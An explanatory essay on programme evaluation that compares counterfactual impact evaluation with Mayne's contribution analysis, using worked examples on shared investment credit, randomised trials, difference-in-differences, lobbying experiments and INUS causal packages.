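# Contribution and Attribution: How Evaluators Judge Outcomes with Many Causes

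## Outcomes with many causes and the words evaluators use for them

Programme evaluation is the study of whether a policy, project or campaign achieved its aims. Governments, aid agencies, development banks and charitable foundations commission evaluations to decide what to fund and to account for what they have spent. Evaluators can often measure whether conditions improved, but it is harder to work out what part a particular programme played, because it was rarely the only influence.

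Suppose a development bank and a partner each put money into a project that raises £100 million, and neither would have invested without the other. Ton, Mayne and colleagues (2019), in *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects*, examine how much of the money the bank can claim to have brought about in such cases. Their example is CDC, the UK government's development finance institution (British International Investment since 2022), which tries to draw private money into developing countries. They find two defensible answers. One is that CDC can claim the full £100 million, because the project would have raised nothing without it. The partner can claim the same amount for the same reason, so the two claims add up to £200 million, twice what the project raised. The other answer is that neither can claim anything, because neither would have achieved anything without the other.

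The answers differ because one starts with both investors on board, where removing one loses £100 million, and the other starts with neither, where adding one changes nothing.

This matters when somebody adds up results. A ministry that funds both organisations and sums their reports will report £200 million to parliament. An impact investing fund that pays bonuses for money mobilised may pay twice for the same money. Ton and colleagues say it is sensible for each party to claim a part of the result, but they then raise the awkward question of how much each should claim.

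### The basic terms

An *intervention* is the programme, policy, grant or campaign an evaluator is judging. Its outcomes are the changes that follow. For a training scheme, running courses is an activity, and people finding work is the hoped-for outcome. An *intermediate outcome* is a change on the way to the final goal. CDC's core mandate is to generate employment, so a firm's decision to invest in a country it used to avoid is an intermediate outcome. For a group campaigning for a new law, a legislator's adoption of the group's proposal would be one.

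A *theory of change* is a step-by-step account of how people expect an intervention to lead to an outcome, with the assumption behind each step. Ton and colleagues remark that evaluators seem to use the term for anything with boxes and arrows, but themselves reserve it for accounts that state the assumptions. They call the sequence of steps alone an impact pathway. In one of CDC's pathways, CDC backs a project in a place that private investors avoid, the project does well, investors who were watching closely put money into similar projects, and in time sentiment in the wider market improves. The third step rests on the assumption that those investors see the project's success as a sign of their own prospects and not as the result of, say, a subsidy they could never get.

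The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the intervention. White (2009), in *Some Reflections on Current Debates in Impact Evaluation*, gives the usual definition of impact in terms of it:

impact = Y₁ − Y₀

Here Y₁ is the value of an indicator with the intervention and Y₀ is its value without it. If 80 of every 100 children in a district can read after a reading programme, and 65 would have learned to read anyway, the impact is 15 children in every 100. Nobody can observe Y₀, the counterfactual, because the programme did take place, so evaluators have to construct it. They often use a comparison group of similar people whom the programme did not reach. White points out that critics tend to confuse the counterfactual with the comparison group. A comparison group is one way to estimate a counterfactual, and evaluators sometimes do so without one.

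A *causal package* is a set of factors that together were enough to produce an outcome. Befani gives an example in *Models of Causality and Causal Inference*, a review for the UK's aid ministry. Pupils need books, good teachers, regular attendance and some incentive to study. With any three of these their performance stays low, and with all four it jumps to high. If a project supplies books to schools that already have the other three, its evaluators will see performance go from low to high and credit the books with the entire gain. Evaluators of teacher recruitment in schools that lacked only teachers will likewise credit the teachers with the entire gain. This is the investors' problem with four parties instead of two, and four separate evaluations could together report four times the improvement that occurred.

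A *contributory cause* is a necessary part of a causal package, a set of factors that together produced an outcome. It was not enough alone, and another package might have produced the same outcome. The idea comes from the philosopher John Mackie, who in 1974 described an INUS cause as an insufficient but necessary part of a package that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Befani explains it with a fire. Leaking gas and a lit cigarette can start one together, but neither can alone. Striking a match on a phosphorus surface can also start a fire, so the gas and cigarette are not the only way to start one. In *Making causal claims* (2012), the Canadian evaluator John Mayne applies the idea to evaluation. He argues that an intervention can properly be said to make a difference if it was a necessary part of a package that was sufficient for the result, even though it was neither necessary nor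 sufficient by itself.

Befani varies the fire example by changing where it happens. Someone who has often smoked at home without harm will blame the gas for a fire there. After the same accident at a petrol station, that person will blame the cigarette, because they are used to gas fumes there without anyone smoking. Both fires have the same two causes, but the person compares each one with what normally happens in that place.

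Something can be a contributory cause of an outcome without making a difference against the counterfactual. In the £100 million example, if another development bank had stood ready to take CDC's place on the same terms, the project would have raised its money without CDC, so CDC made no difference. Yet CDC's money was a needed part of the package that actually funded the project. Evaluators could therefore correctly report either that CDC made no difference or that it was a contributory cause, depending on which question they asked.

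### Two meanings of "attribution"

The word that causes the most trouble in this field is "attribution". Its main technical meaning is establishing, by comparison with a counterfactual, that an intervention caused a change and, usually, how large the change was. Itad (2017), a consultancy, defines it as establishing a causal link between an observed change and a specific intervention, and reports that donors want programmes to show "whether, and to what extent" their interventions caused the results they report. ECG's *Attributing Outcomes to the Project*, guidance from the group in which the development banks' evaluators cooperate, defines impact evaluation as quantifying the net change attributable to a project, usually by building a plausible counterfactual. It also notes that attribution becomes trivial low down the chain of results. Evaluators can tell who built a clinic without a comparison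 group, but they may need one to find out why fewer infants died.

In its other sense, attribution means dividing up a result. An *attribution share* is the percentage of a joint outcome credited to one contributor, and all the contributors' shares should add up to 100 per cent. A funder that paid 40 per cent of a project's costs and claims 40 per cent of the jobs is dividing up the result without making any comparison.

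People confuse the two partly because they sometimes give the same figure. Suppose a reading programme raises test scores by 5 points and a school meals programme raises them by 10, each whether or not the other is running. The joint gain is 15 points, a third of it from the reading programme and two thirds from the meals. Because the differences add up to the total, they also give the shares, and nobody has to say which sense they meant. When causes work only in combination, the differences no longer add up to the total. The two investors' differences add up to 200 per cent of the result, and the comparison that produced them provides no rule for reducing them to 100.

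Howard White, an economist and longtime leading advocate of impact evaluation in development, thinks much of the dispute over the word "attribution" arises because critics mistake it for *sole* attribution. They argue that many factors affect an outcome, so nobody can attribute it to one intervention and evaluators should look for contribution instead. If 80 of every 100 children can read and an evaluator attributes 15 of those readers to a reading programme, the other 65 are still left to parents, teachers and other causes, and the figure of 15 shows how much the programme contributed. White therefore calls the demand for contribution in place of attribution "definitional".

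This is right for the reading programme, and it resolves many complaints about attribution as evaluators practise it. It helps less with the two investors, because there the comparison attributes the whole result to each of them. A critic who objects to that has noticed a real difficulty in dividing the result, but the comparisons are sound because each investor's withdrawal would have cost £100 million.

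Evaluators use "attribution" and "contribution" inconsistently. Rogers (2014), in *Overview*, a guide to strategies for establishing causes, notes that people call the same process causal attribution, causal contribution or causal inference. Mayne's own method is called contribution analysis, but in the 2008 version that Ton and colleagues reproduce, the first step is to "set out the attribution problem". By 2012 Mayne had reworded the step to refer to a cause–effect issue. A textbook chapter, Brousselle's *Contribution analysis* (2026), explains that the method examines contribution "rather than the attribution", and on the same page quotes Mayne in 1999 asking "How much of the success (or failure) can we attribute to the program?" The two words are also used more loosely for different strengths of proof. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), a review of the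 method's first quarter-century, describes attribution as proving that an intervention caused the outcomes and contribution as giving the best available evidence that it helped. The clearest practice is to use "attribution" only for the comparison and "attribution share" for a percentage of the credit.

### Why the question became pressing

Governments could ignore the problem of multiple causes as long as they reported only on their activities. A labour ministry can count the courses it ran without considering causes. Once it has to report how many people found work, the figure also depends on the state of the economy and the work of every other agency that affects employment.

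During the 1990s governments began to demand that second kind of report. Canada's experience shaped the methods because Mayne worked in its federal audit office, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada. The office's *Implementing Results-Based Management* follows up its 1996 review of the subject. Progress was slow, and a chapter of the office's *Report of the Auditor General* (2000) is titled "Managing Departments for Results: Not There Yet". Mayne's *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (2001) starts from this new culture of accountability for results and outcomes. In a 1999 passage that Brousselle quotes, Mayne had already noted that officials can often measure whether the intended outcomes are occurring, but that it is harder to determine what the programme contributed to them.

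According to Nielsen and Lemire, Mayne first proposed contribution analysis in 1999 as a practical way to make existing monitoring data more useful to managers, and only about a decade later turned it into a method for evaluating complex programmes.

Foreign aid went through a similar change. Vaessen's *Dealing with attribution in an increasingly interconnected and policy-saturated world* credits a 2006 paper from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, with giving new impetus to impact evaluation in development and its funding. *Addressing attribution of cause and effect in small n impact evaluations* (White and Phillips, 2012) reports that by 2012 a "results agenda" was gaining influence among donors, and agencies had to show that their spending made a difference. Vaessen, writing as a World Bank evaluator, thinks strict attribution is too narrow a response, because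 funders also need to know how an intervention works, for whom and in what circumstances.

The people who pay for evaluations still ask how large a programme's effect was. Mayne often argued that they should rephrase the question, but recognised that in practice they would keep asking "how much". They ask because a minister who must account to parliament for a whole aid budget needs figures that add up across programmes, which narrative accounts of contribution do not provide. Ton and colleagues describe the result as a paradox in which commissioners pose "legitimate but unanswerable questions".

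### Five views, two disagreements

Evaluators have settled into roughly five positions.

- White and many economists hold that an evaluator should measure the difference an intervention made against a counterfactual, by experiment where possible.
- Mayne's contribution analysis, which Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, offers for cases where an experiment is not practical, tests a theory of change in six steps and ends in a *contribution claim*: a reasoned statement that the intervention was a contributory cause, with how and why.
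- Practitioners of *process tracing* take a single case, ask which pieces of evidence the favoured explanation and its rivals would each predict, and report how confident the evidence entitles them to be.
- Some evaluators of advocacy would rather judge campaigners by the effects close to their own work and by their skill, on the ground that the final vote depends on too much else.
- Others want a number for each contributor's share, so that funders can compare results and add them up.

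These positions overlap. Mayne worked with Barbara Befani on combining contribution analysis with process tracing, and with Ton on ways to roughly estimate the size of a contribution. The positions differ on two questions.

Evaluators disagree about whether "how much of this was yours?" has an answer when the causes worked only together. Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, thinks there is probably no quantitative answer even to the question of which factor mattered more. Ton and colleagues, including Mayne, agree that no estimate is possible where actors achieve nothing except in combination, but think that in many other settings an evaluator with enough resources can find a plausible range. Those who calculate shares go further and supply a rule for dividing even the investors' £100 million.

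A finding of contribution can be trusted only if a *rival explanation*, in which the intervention played no real part, has a fair chance of being accepted. Critics doubt that it does. Commenting on Mayne's *Making causal claims*, the evaluator Rick Davies worries that talk of "likely" necessity and "likely" sufficiency makes contribution too easy to claim. He quotes a warning from fellow evaluator Michael Patton that contribution may be a criterion "so weak that a finding of no contribution is extremely unlikely".

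## The case for measuring the difference a programme made

By 2006 governments, aid agencies and charities had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on social programmes in developing countries. *When Will We Ever Learn* (Savedoff, Levine and Birdsall, 2006) reported that they knew relatively little about what difference most of that spending had made. The report came from a working group that the Center for Global Development had convened to find out why, and it called the problem the "evaluation gap". In one of its examples, reviewers examined 127 studies of 258 community health insurance schemes and found that only two of the studies could separate the effects of a scheme from everything else going on at the time.

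The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which Howard White later directed, set out to fill that gap by funding better studies. Like the 2006 report, 3ie measures impact against the counterfactual, an approach White (2011) calls "with versus without" analysis in *An Introduction to the Use of Randomized Control Trials*. Many people in aid agencies use "impact" for any long-term effect, and White thinks a good deal of the argument between the two sides comes from this difference in meaning.

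The report's main argument is an analogy with medicine. No responsible doctor would prescribe a strong drug that nobody had tested, but governments rely on much weaker evidence when they roll out programmes meant to change how people behave and earn a living. Some of these programmes do harm. An American scheme called Scared Straight took teenagers at risk of offending on prison visits, and its supporters thought it too obviously useful to need a trial. Nine randomised experiments eventually showed that the visits increased delinquency.

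Savedoff and colleagues also explain why agencies seldom run such studies. Anyone can use a study's findings, but one agency has to pay for the study and risk an embarrassing result, so each has a reason to wait for the others. In 2022 the Center for Global Development returned to the subject in *Breakthrough to Policy Use*, which described tremendous progress. But in its summary of the follow-up work, *Reinvigorating Impact Evaluation for Global Development*, the Center acknowledges that the effects of most development spending remain unknown.

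### Why the obvious comparisons mislead

Comparing people before and after a programme is the easiest way to judge it, but it can be misleading. Savedoff and colleagues describe an American summer scheme for disadvantaged teenagers. Those who took part fell half a grade in reading over the summer, while similar teenagers left out by a random draw fell a full grade. The scheme had halved the loss, but a before-and-after comparison would have made it look like a failure.

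Comparing participants with everyone else is no more reliable, because the two groups usually differed to begin with. White gives the example of infant mortality in Bangladesh, where in 2004, 115 of every 1,000 babies born in hospital died, compared with 67 of every 1,000 born elsewhere. Most mothers gave birth at home and went to hospital when something was wrong, so hospitals handled the riskier births. Evaluators call this problem *selection bias*, which arises when whatever brings people into a programme also affects their outcomes.

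Statistical adjustment does not always remove selection bias. Several studies of American job training in the 1970s and 1980s compared trainees with people who had similar recorded characteristics and found that the trainees earned less. But the trainees had entered the programme after failing to find work, for reasons the records did not capture. When researchers instead chose trainees at random from eligible applicants, they found that training raised earnings.

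### A randomised trial, with numbers

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the programme, and evaluators compare the averages of the two groups:

estimated impact = average outcome with the programme − average outcome without it

Suppose 1,000 unemployed people apply for a training scheme with 500 places, and the organisers fill the places by lottery. A year later, 300 of the 500 winners (60 per cent) and 240 of the 500 losers (48 per cent) have jobs. The estimated impact is 60 − 48 = 12 percentage points, so about 60 of the winners have jobs because of the scheme. An evaluator who only compared the winners before and after the scheme would have credited it with all 300 jobs.

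The lottery draws both groups from the same applicants, so they should be alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, including traits nobody recorded. This holds only if the groups are large. White illustrated this by drawing random samples from a 2007 survey of Zambian women. With one woman in each group, the two had 12 and 9 years of schooling. With 2,000 women in all, the groups averaged 5.2 and 5.4 years. Even in the training example, chance could move the estimate by about six points either way.

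Many programmes serve whole villages or schools, so evaluators have to randomise villages or schools rather than individuals. The number of villages then matters far more than the number of people surveyed, because neighbours resemble one another. White warns that a manager's offer to survey half as many villages but twice as many people in each would badly weaken the study, even though the total number of people surveyed stays the same.

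A randomised trial can be simple. To find out whether a second teacher would help, the Indian charity Seva Mandir added one at 21 of its 42 informal education centres, chosen at random. Those centres opened on more days, but their pupils' test scores did not improve, and the charity moved its money to more promising programmes. Because the trial measured an intermediate outcome as well as the final one, it also showed which step in the theory of change had failed.

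The usual objection is that withholding help from the control group is wrong. White replies that most programmes cannot reach everyone at once. Mexico's cash transfer scheme Progresa began in 506 communities. A random half got the money first, and the other half served as the comparison for two years before joining. White is less comfortable with studies that survey poor people and then leave them with nothing, and says that researchers have paid too little attention to this.

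### Difference-in-differences, with numbers

Often evaluators have no lottery to use. Suppose a government sets up a school improvement fund that only the poorest districts can use. The table below gives invented exam pass rates, in per cent.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with the fund | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Districts without it | 60 | 68 | +8 |
| Gap | −20 | −13 | +7 |

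A *difference-in-differences* estimate subtracts the change in the other districts from the change in the poor ones, which gives (55 − 40) − (68 − 60) = 7 points. Any lasting disadvantage of the poor districts, such as crowded homes or less educated parents, affects both of their figures and so cancels out. An evaluator who looked only at the "after" column would conclude that the fund had lowered pass rates by 13 points, and one who looked only at the first row would conclude that it had raised them by 15.

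The estimate assumes that the poor districts would also have gained eight points without the fund, which nobody can check directly. If the government had raised teachers' pay in those districts in the same years, and that alone had added five points, the fund's true effect would be two points.

Evaluators have other designs for such cases. In *matching*, they pair each participant with a non-participant who, on the recorded facts, was about equally likely to join, but the two may still differ in ways that weren't recorded. In *regression discontinuity*, they compare people just above and just below a cut-off, such as the poverty score that decides who qualifies. White considers this the best of the three at dealing with unrecorded differences, but it measures the effect only on people near the cut-off.

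### Whether the method ignores other causes

The training lottery supports White's point that attribution does not mean sole attribution. Among the losers, 48 per cent found work through an improving economy, family contacts or their own persistence. The same causes also helped winners find work, so the 12-point difference between the groups' employment rates is what the training added.

So the estimate accounts for other causes but also depends on them. White points out that if a second programme reaches both groups during a trial, the trial measures the first programme's effect in the presence of the second. Correct estimates of the same training scheme's effect might be 12 points in a boom and two in a slump.

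White's claim is also narrower than many funders would like, because donors who ask about attribution often mean attribution to their own agency. White asks only what the intervention did, regardless of who paid for it. A trial could therefore measure how many jobs the project backed by CDC and its partner created, but not how many to credit to each of them.

Where causes work in combination, a *factorial* trial can measure how much the combination adds. White gives the example of small loans and business training, which may reinforce each other. To test them, evaluators assign people at random to four groups: loan only, training only, both and neither. Suppose average monthly incomes afterwards are as follows.

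| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | $100 | $103 |
| Loan | $105 | $120 |

Alone, the loan adds $5 and the training adds $3. Together they add $20, which is $12 more than the sum of the two. That $12 is the *interaction*:

interaction = both − loan only − training only + neither = 120 − 105 − 103 + 100 = 12

The loan is worth $5 to someone without training and $17 to someone with it. An evaluator who tested loans only among trained people would have correctly reported $17 but left readers thinking that loans are always worth that much. The four-group trial shows both values, but it provides no rule for dividing the extra $12 between the loan and the training. This kind of trial also becomes expensive quickly, because testing every combination of two interventions takes four groups and testing every combination of six takes 64.

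### Randomised studies of lobbying

A campaign can contact some of the legislators who vote on a law and leave the others alone. Evaluators can then compare how the two groups vote, even though the law passes or fails only once.

Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, has done this twice. He worked with coalitions that were already urging citizens to contact their lawmakers about major bills and that gave permission for the study (MSUToday, 2023). In New Hampshire, only a random selection of state legislators received the campaign's emails. Bergan concluded that the effect on legislators was substantial (quoted in Better Democracy NZ, *Does grassroots lobbying work*, 2009).

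The second experiment, with Rick Cole, tested the idea in another state, using phone calls. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, reports that Michigan legislators who received at least one call from a constituent were 11 to 12 per cent more likely to support the bill, regardless of their party, their gender or how competitive their district was. The abstract quoted in Washington Monthly shows that these are percentage points. If 50 of every 100 legislators would have backed the bill without a call, 61 or 62 would back it after a call.

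That is a large effect for a phone call, and there are reasons to be cautious about its size. Michigan's legislature has only 148 seats. If an experimenter split them at random into two equal groups, and half the members favoured a bill anyway, the groups would differ by eight points or more about one time in three without any calls. Adjusting for party reduces this chance variation, and two experiments that find effects in the same direction are stronger evidence than either alone. It is also unclear whether the result applies to other legislatures. *Writing Your Representatives*, an online essay that uses these two experiments to argue for contacting lawmakers, acknowledges that members of Congress represent far more people and so get more mail.

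In *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman report an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation told a random selection of the offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew about the donations. Since all the visitors were donors, the offices were reacting to the information and not to some other quality that donors share.

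In a short summary of the work, Kalla and Broockman add that these were ordinary donors and that big donors must get a hearing far more easily. The claim about big donors is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, or whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

Professional lobbyists have done less well. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures, in which lobbyists gave policy information to some legislators and not to others. The experiments found no evidence that this shifted legislators' positions. The same information did shift positions when a member of the legislature's own staff supplied it. Bergan's results concern calls from voters, so these findings do not overturn them. They do suggest that the effect of lobbying depends on who does it, and that a campaign cannot assume its effect will be the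 same size as that of another kind of lobbying.

Enough of this research now exists that reviews such as *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), by the American education campaign group 50CAN, give whole chapters to grassroots lobbying and to who gets access. But all the experiments above measure an intermediate outcome, either a meeting, a stated position or one legislator's vote. A campaign that added 12 points of support would rescue a bill that was three votes short but not one that was forty short. Legislators also talk to each other, so if those who got calls persuaded colleagues who got none, the comparison would understate the calls' effect.

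### Where no comparison group exists

Supporters of the method accept that it cannot answer every question. Savedoff and colleagues exclude questions for which nobody can construct a credible counterfactual, such as when a country should fix its exchange rate. White and Phillips discuss "small n" evaluations, which have too few cases for a statistical comparison. These include evaluations of national reforms, efforts to strengthen a single organisation, and advocacy campaigns aimed at national policy. White (2011) recalls an old suggestion that perhaps 5 per cent of aid money goes to programmes that could have a randomised trial, and replies that this would still mean many more trials, since almost nobody had run any at the time.

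Evaluators can measure the effects of some national policies even when no untreated group exists. If a country opens health insurance to everybody, for example, they can visit a random half of villages to explain how to enrol, which White and Phillips call an *encouragement* design. Suppose 40 per cent of families enrol in the visited villages and 20 per cent elsewhere, and medical bills average $4 lower per family in the visited villages. If the visits affected bills only by raising enrolment, the extra fifth of families account for the whole gap, so the insurance saved each of them about $20 on average. The estimate would be wrong if the visits also changed bills in another way, such as by teaching people to wash their hands. The method also needs a policy that people can choose whether to take up, so it would not work for an exchange rate.

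For the rest, White offers no equally strong substitute. In *Can we do small n impact evaluations*, White, 3ie's director, explains that 3ie funds only studies built around a large comparison. More than 200 reviewers had screened over 1,300 such proposals and largely agreed on what a good one looks like. White suspects that ten evaluators judging small-n proposals would not agree even on that. White and Phillips also distrust asking the people involved what made the difference, because people tend to overstate their own part in events. In *Replace Impact Evaluation with Contribution Analysis*, Ton (2024) instead sees the difficulty of measuring net effects as the reason to try other methods, and argues that Mayne's work opened the field to them.

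The limits of statistical impact evaluation also apply to claims about its own influence. White lists whether a particular impact evaluation influenced policy among the questions with too few cases for statistical analysis, yet such influence is a large part of the case for paying for evaluations. Savedoff and colleagues report that the Progresa evaluation is widely credited with saving the programme when an opposition government took office in Mexico. This is a single case with no comparison showing what would have happened without the evaluation, so anyone who believes the claim is relying on some other kind of evidence.

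## The case for contribution analysis

Contribution analysis is a way to organise evidence about causes that doesn't depend on a comparison case. The evaluator sets out a theory of change, checks whether each link in it held, and looks for anything else that could have produced the same result. To test the claim that an evaluation saved Progresa, Mexico's cash transfer programme, an evaluator would ask whether the incoming government had planned to close it, whether officials read the study before deciding to keep it, and whether they had other reasons to keep it, such as fear of angering the families who received the money.

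### From monitoring data to an alternative to experiments

Mayne began with the smaller problem of making monitoring data more useful. According to Nielsen and Lemire, his 1999 paper from Canada's audit office sketched nine elements of a "performance story", an account of a programme's achievements based mostly on figures managers already held. A 2001 article reworked the idea into six steps. It was still about performance measurement, and according to BetterEvaluation, an online library of evaluation methods, it included a section on recognising the limits of measurement. At this stage Mayne regarded counterfactual designs as the better way to establish causes, and contribution analysis as what a manager could do without one.

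Few people tried contribution analysis at first. Nielsen and Lemire found one published application from the early years. Two evaluators had used the method to monitor outcomes in Fiji, and they reported that it had improved both the monitoring and the programme's theory of change.

Mayne's four-page brief of 2008 kept the six steps but offered them to evaluators as well as managers, and added four conditions for inferring a cause. From about then Mayne also grew sceptical of treating counterfactual designs as the gold standard. By 2011 Mayne was arguing that they are often impractical, inappropriate or impossible for complex programmes in complex settings, and that contribution analysis "builds a case for reasonably inferring causality" without a counterfactual design.

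In *Contribution analysis applied*, Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire (2010) were uneasy about the growing ambition. They found that the method had attracted a lot of attention but that few studies appeared to have used it, and that its theory needed more work now that it was competing with experiments. Both the use of the method and work on its theory soon increased. Several panels discussed it at the European Evaluation Society's 2010 conference, which Mayne did not attend, and two years later he edited a special issue of the journal *Evaluation* on it. Ton connects its spread with a wider move in the field away from measuring net effects alone. Nielsen and Lemire later counted 33 articles by other authors in the main evaluation journals between 2001 and 2023.

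Nielsen and Lemire also stress that Mayne was a practitioner, not a theorist, and that he worked out the theory behind the method afterwards in long exchanges with colleagues. So the six steps came about a decade before the account of causation that now justifies them.

### The six steps

The 2008 brief illustrates the six steps with a project that tried to improve planning, monitoring and evaluation in agricultural research organisations. Project staff provided information, ran workshops and helped the organisations change how they worked. A team published an evaluation of the project in 2000, before the six steps existed. Mayne used it to show which steps the team had in effect taken and what else it could usefully have done.

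In step 1 the evaluator sets out the attribution problem by acknowledging that the results may have other causes and deciding exactly what to ask about them. The evaluator also decides how strong the proof must be for the decision that depends on it, and lists the other likely influences. For the research organisations, these included a general push for public sector reform and pressure from donors, either of which could have led an organisation to improve its planning without any workshops.

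In step 1, Mayne also advises evaluators to check plausibility by comparing the size of the programme with the size of the problem, and to reconsider the whole exercise if an important contribution is unlikely. For example, a series of workshops could change how a research institute plans its work, but an evaluator looking for their effect on a country's harvests would probably find nothing useful, however careful the method.

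In step 2, the evaluator works out the theory of change and the risks to it. The table below restates the table in Mayne's brief in simpler words.

| Link in the chain | What has to be true | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops and advice lead organisations to try better planning and evaluation | The right people take part, and practical help persuades them to try it | Organisations adopt it only in part, to look interested to donors |
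| Trying the new systems leads organisations to make them routine | Support continues, and other influences push the same way | The trials do not prove their worth, or pressure for accountability fades |
| Routine use leads to better management | The systems help managers to use their resources well | The systems become a burden, or managers do not really value evidence |
| Better management leads to better agricultural programmes | Management is what was holding the programmes back | Good plans meet poor delivery, or budget cuts hit evaluation first |

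Mayne recommends keeping this simple at first and adding detail where the analysis needs it. The middle column is the important one. An evaluator who had drawn only the chain of results would see new planning documents after the workshops and think the first link had held. The risk in the right-hand column is a reason to look further, since an organisation can write a planning document for its donors and never open it again.

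The evaluator also marks how far the programme's influence extends. Staff control whether a workshop happens and directly influence the people who attend. They influence agricultural programmes only indirectly, because they never meet most of the people who run them and many other things affect the result. Expectations are usually clear for the early links and vague for the late ones. If the people involved disagree about how the programme works, the evaluator keeps the competing theories and looks for evidence on the links where the theories differ.

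In step 3 the evaluator gathers existing evidence on whether the activities and results happened, on the assumptions, and on the other influences. Attendance records might show who came to the workshops, and earlier research might show whether better-managed institutes produce better programmes. Mayne doesn't expect new research on outside influences at this point, only a reasonable effort to collect what people already know about them.

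Step 4 produces the first draft of the *contribution story*, which is the theory of change together with the evidence for and against each link. The evaluator reads it critically to find the links where the evidence is thin, the logic is doubtful or the people involved disagree. So far the evaluator has mostly talked to people and read, and the draft shows where new data would be worth the money.

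Evaluators collect new data in step 5. Mayne's suggestions include surveys, case studies, a separate evaluation of one weak component, and a comparison of results where staff ran the programme differently. For the agricultural project, Mayne would have liked more work on the other influences, partly through comparisons with similar organisations that had not taken part.

In step 6, the evaluator revises the story in light of the new data. Suppose the evaluator visits 20 institutes that took part and 20 that did not, and asks whether managers use the new plans when they set budgets. If managers do so at 16 of the participating institutes and only 5 of the others, donor pressure on all 40 cannot explain the gap. Eager institutes may have been the ones that signed up, which is selection bias again, so the evaluator might then check how staff chose the participants. If the counts are 16 and 15,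 the story needs rewriting, because institutes seem to have changed for reasons that had little to do with the workshops. In either case, the evaluator can return to step 4 and repeat the process.

Contribution analysis does not favour any research design, and an evaluator who can get a comparison for one link should use it. Seva Mandir's trial of second teachers, for example, would fit into step 5 of a larger analysis. Mayne gave up only the idea that a whole programme must be judged by a single comparison.

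### When the evidence supports a cause

A finished story has to meet the four conditions in the 2008 brief. TASO, an English centre for evidence on access to higher education, gives these conditions convenient names in its briefing *Contribution analysis*.

- *Plausibility*: the programme had a reasoned theory of change, with sound assumptions that at least some of the main people involved accepted.
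- *Fidelity*: staff carried out the activities.
- *Verified theory of change*: evidence shows that the expected chain of results occurred.
- *Accounting for other influencing factors*: the evaluator examined the other influences, and either found that they made no significant contribution or recognised the contribution they did make.

Contribution analysis relies on the same argument people use to explain a single event. Someone predicted a particular sequence of changes in advance and gave reasons for expecting it. The changes then occurred in that order after the programme had done its part, and other possible causes do not explain them as well. Anyone who still doubts that the programme mattered has to find something else that would have produced every step.

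An evaluator can also use the conditions to reject a claim in several ways. If the workshops never took place, the claim fails on fidelity. If they took place but no organisation tried the new systems, the first link in the causal chain is missing, and any later improvement in agricultural programmes must have had another cause.

The last condition matters most, because every link in a chain can occur for a reason unrelated to the programme. For example, a new law might require every research institute to plan in the new way. An evaluator who satisfied only the conditions of plausibility, fidelity and a verified theory would then credit the workshops with the law's effects. In 2011 Mayne split this condition in two, separating accounting for other influences from disproving alternative explanations. A rival explanation that leaves out the programme altogether threatens the claim more than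 an influence that worked alongside the programme.

Checking every link thoroughly takes so much time and skill that Delahais and Toulemonde, who had applied the method for five years, wrote in 2012 that they could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions in one evaluation. Mayne's brief had already allowed for this by describing three levels of analysis.

A *minimalist* analysis develops the theory of change, confirms that staff delivered the outputs, and relies on the theory for the rest. In Mayne's example, if nurses have vaccinated the children, an evaluator can assume that the children are immune, because earlier programmes have shown that the vaccine works. For the agricultural project, a funder would learn very little from confirmation that the workshops happened, since nobody has shown that workshops reliably change organisations.

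An analysis of *direct influence* adds evidence that the people the programme reached changed and that, after allowing for other factors, the programme helped change them. Mayne thinks this is enough where research has already established the later benefits. If earlier work shows that research organisations solve complex problems better when they collaborate, an evaluator need only show that the programme got the organisation it worked with to collaborate.

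An analysis of *indirect influence* extends the evidence to the intermediate and final outcomes and supports at least the key parts of the whole theory with facts. For this, the evaluator of the agricultural project would have to find out whether management improved, whether agricultural programmes improved, and what connected the two.

The two cheaper levels rely on other people's research for their later links, and much of the best research on such links comes from trials. We know largely from randomised experiments that vaccines work, so a minimalist analysis of a vaccination programme is convincing because it depends on the kind of study that White recommends. Where no such research exists, an evaluator who stops at one of these levels has assumed the links that a sceptic would most want to check.

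### Contributory causes and a fish farm

By 2012 Mayne had an answer to those who asked what kind of cause the method establishes. It was the contributory cause, which rests on the INUS condition. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, had introduced the condition nine years before the book that Mayne drew on. With letters for the factors, an outcome occurs when the following is true:

(A and B and C) or (D and E)

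Each bracket is a causal package. A is a contributory cause because B and C would not produce the outcome without it. This holds even though A is not enough alone and D and E together would produce the same outcome.

Mayne's example of a causal package in *Making causal claims* is fish farming. In this version, with invented details, a project teaches families to manage a fish pond in the hope that they will eat more fish. The training (A) is useful only to families that have a pond with water all year (B) and can buy young fish and feed (C). Other families start eating more fish because someone finds a steady job (D) and there is a fish market nearby (E).

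| What the family has | Does it eat more fish? |
|---|---|
| Training, a pond and supplies | Yes |
| Training and a pond, but no supplies | No |
| A pond and supplies, but no training | No |
| A steady job and a market, but no training or pond | Yes |

The family without supplies shows that training is not enough. The family without training shows that a pond and supplies are not enough either, so training was a necessary part of what worked for the family in the top row. The family with the job shows that people can get more fish without the project. An evaluator who looked only at that family might think the project was pointless, and one who looked only at the family in the top row might give the project all the credit.

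Some families will have all five things, so both packages will be complete and the evaluator cannot tell from the formula which one gave them the extra fish. The evaluator has to find out whether each family is eating fish from its pond or from the market. Mayne therefore needed the theory of change as well as the formula, which defines a contributory cause. The evidence on each link in the theory shows whether the training was one in this case.

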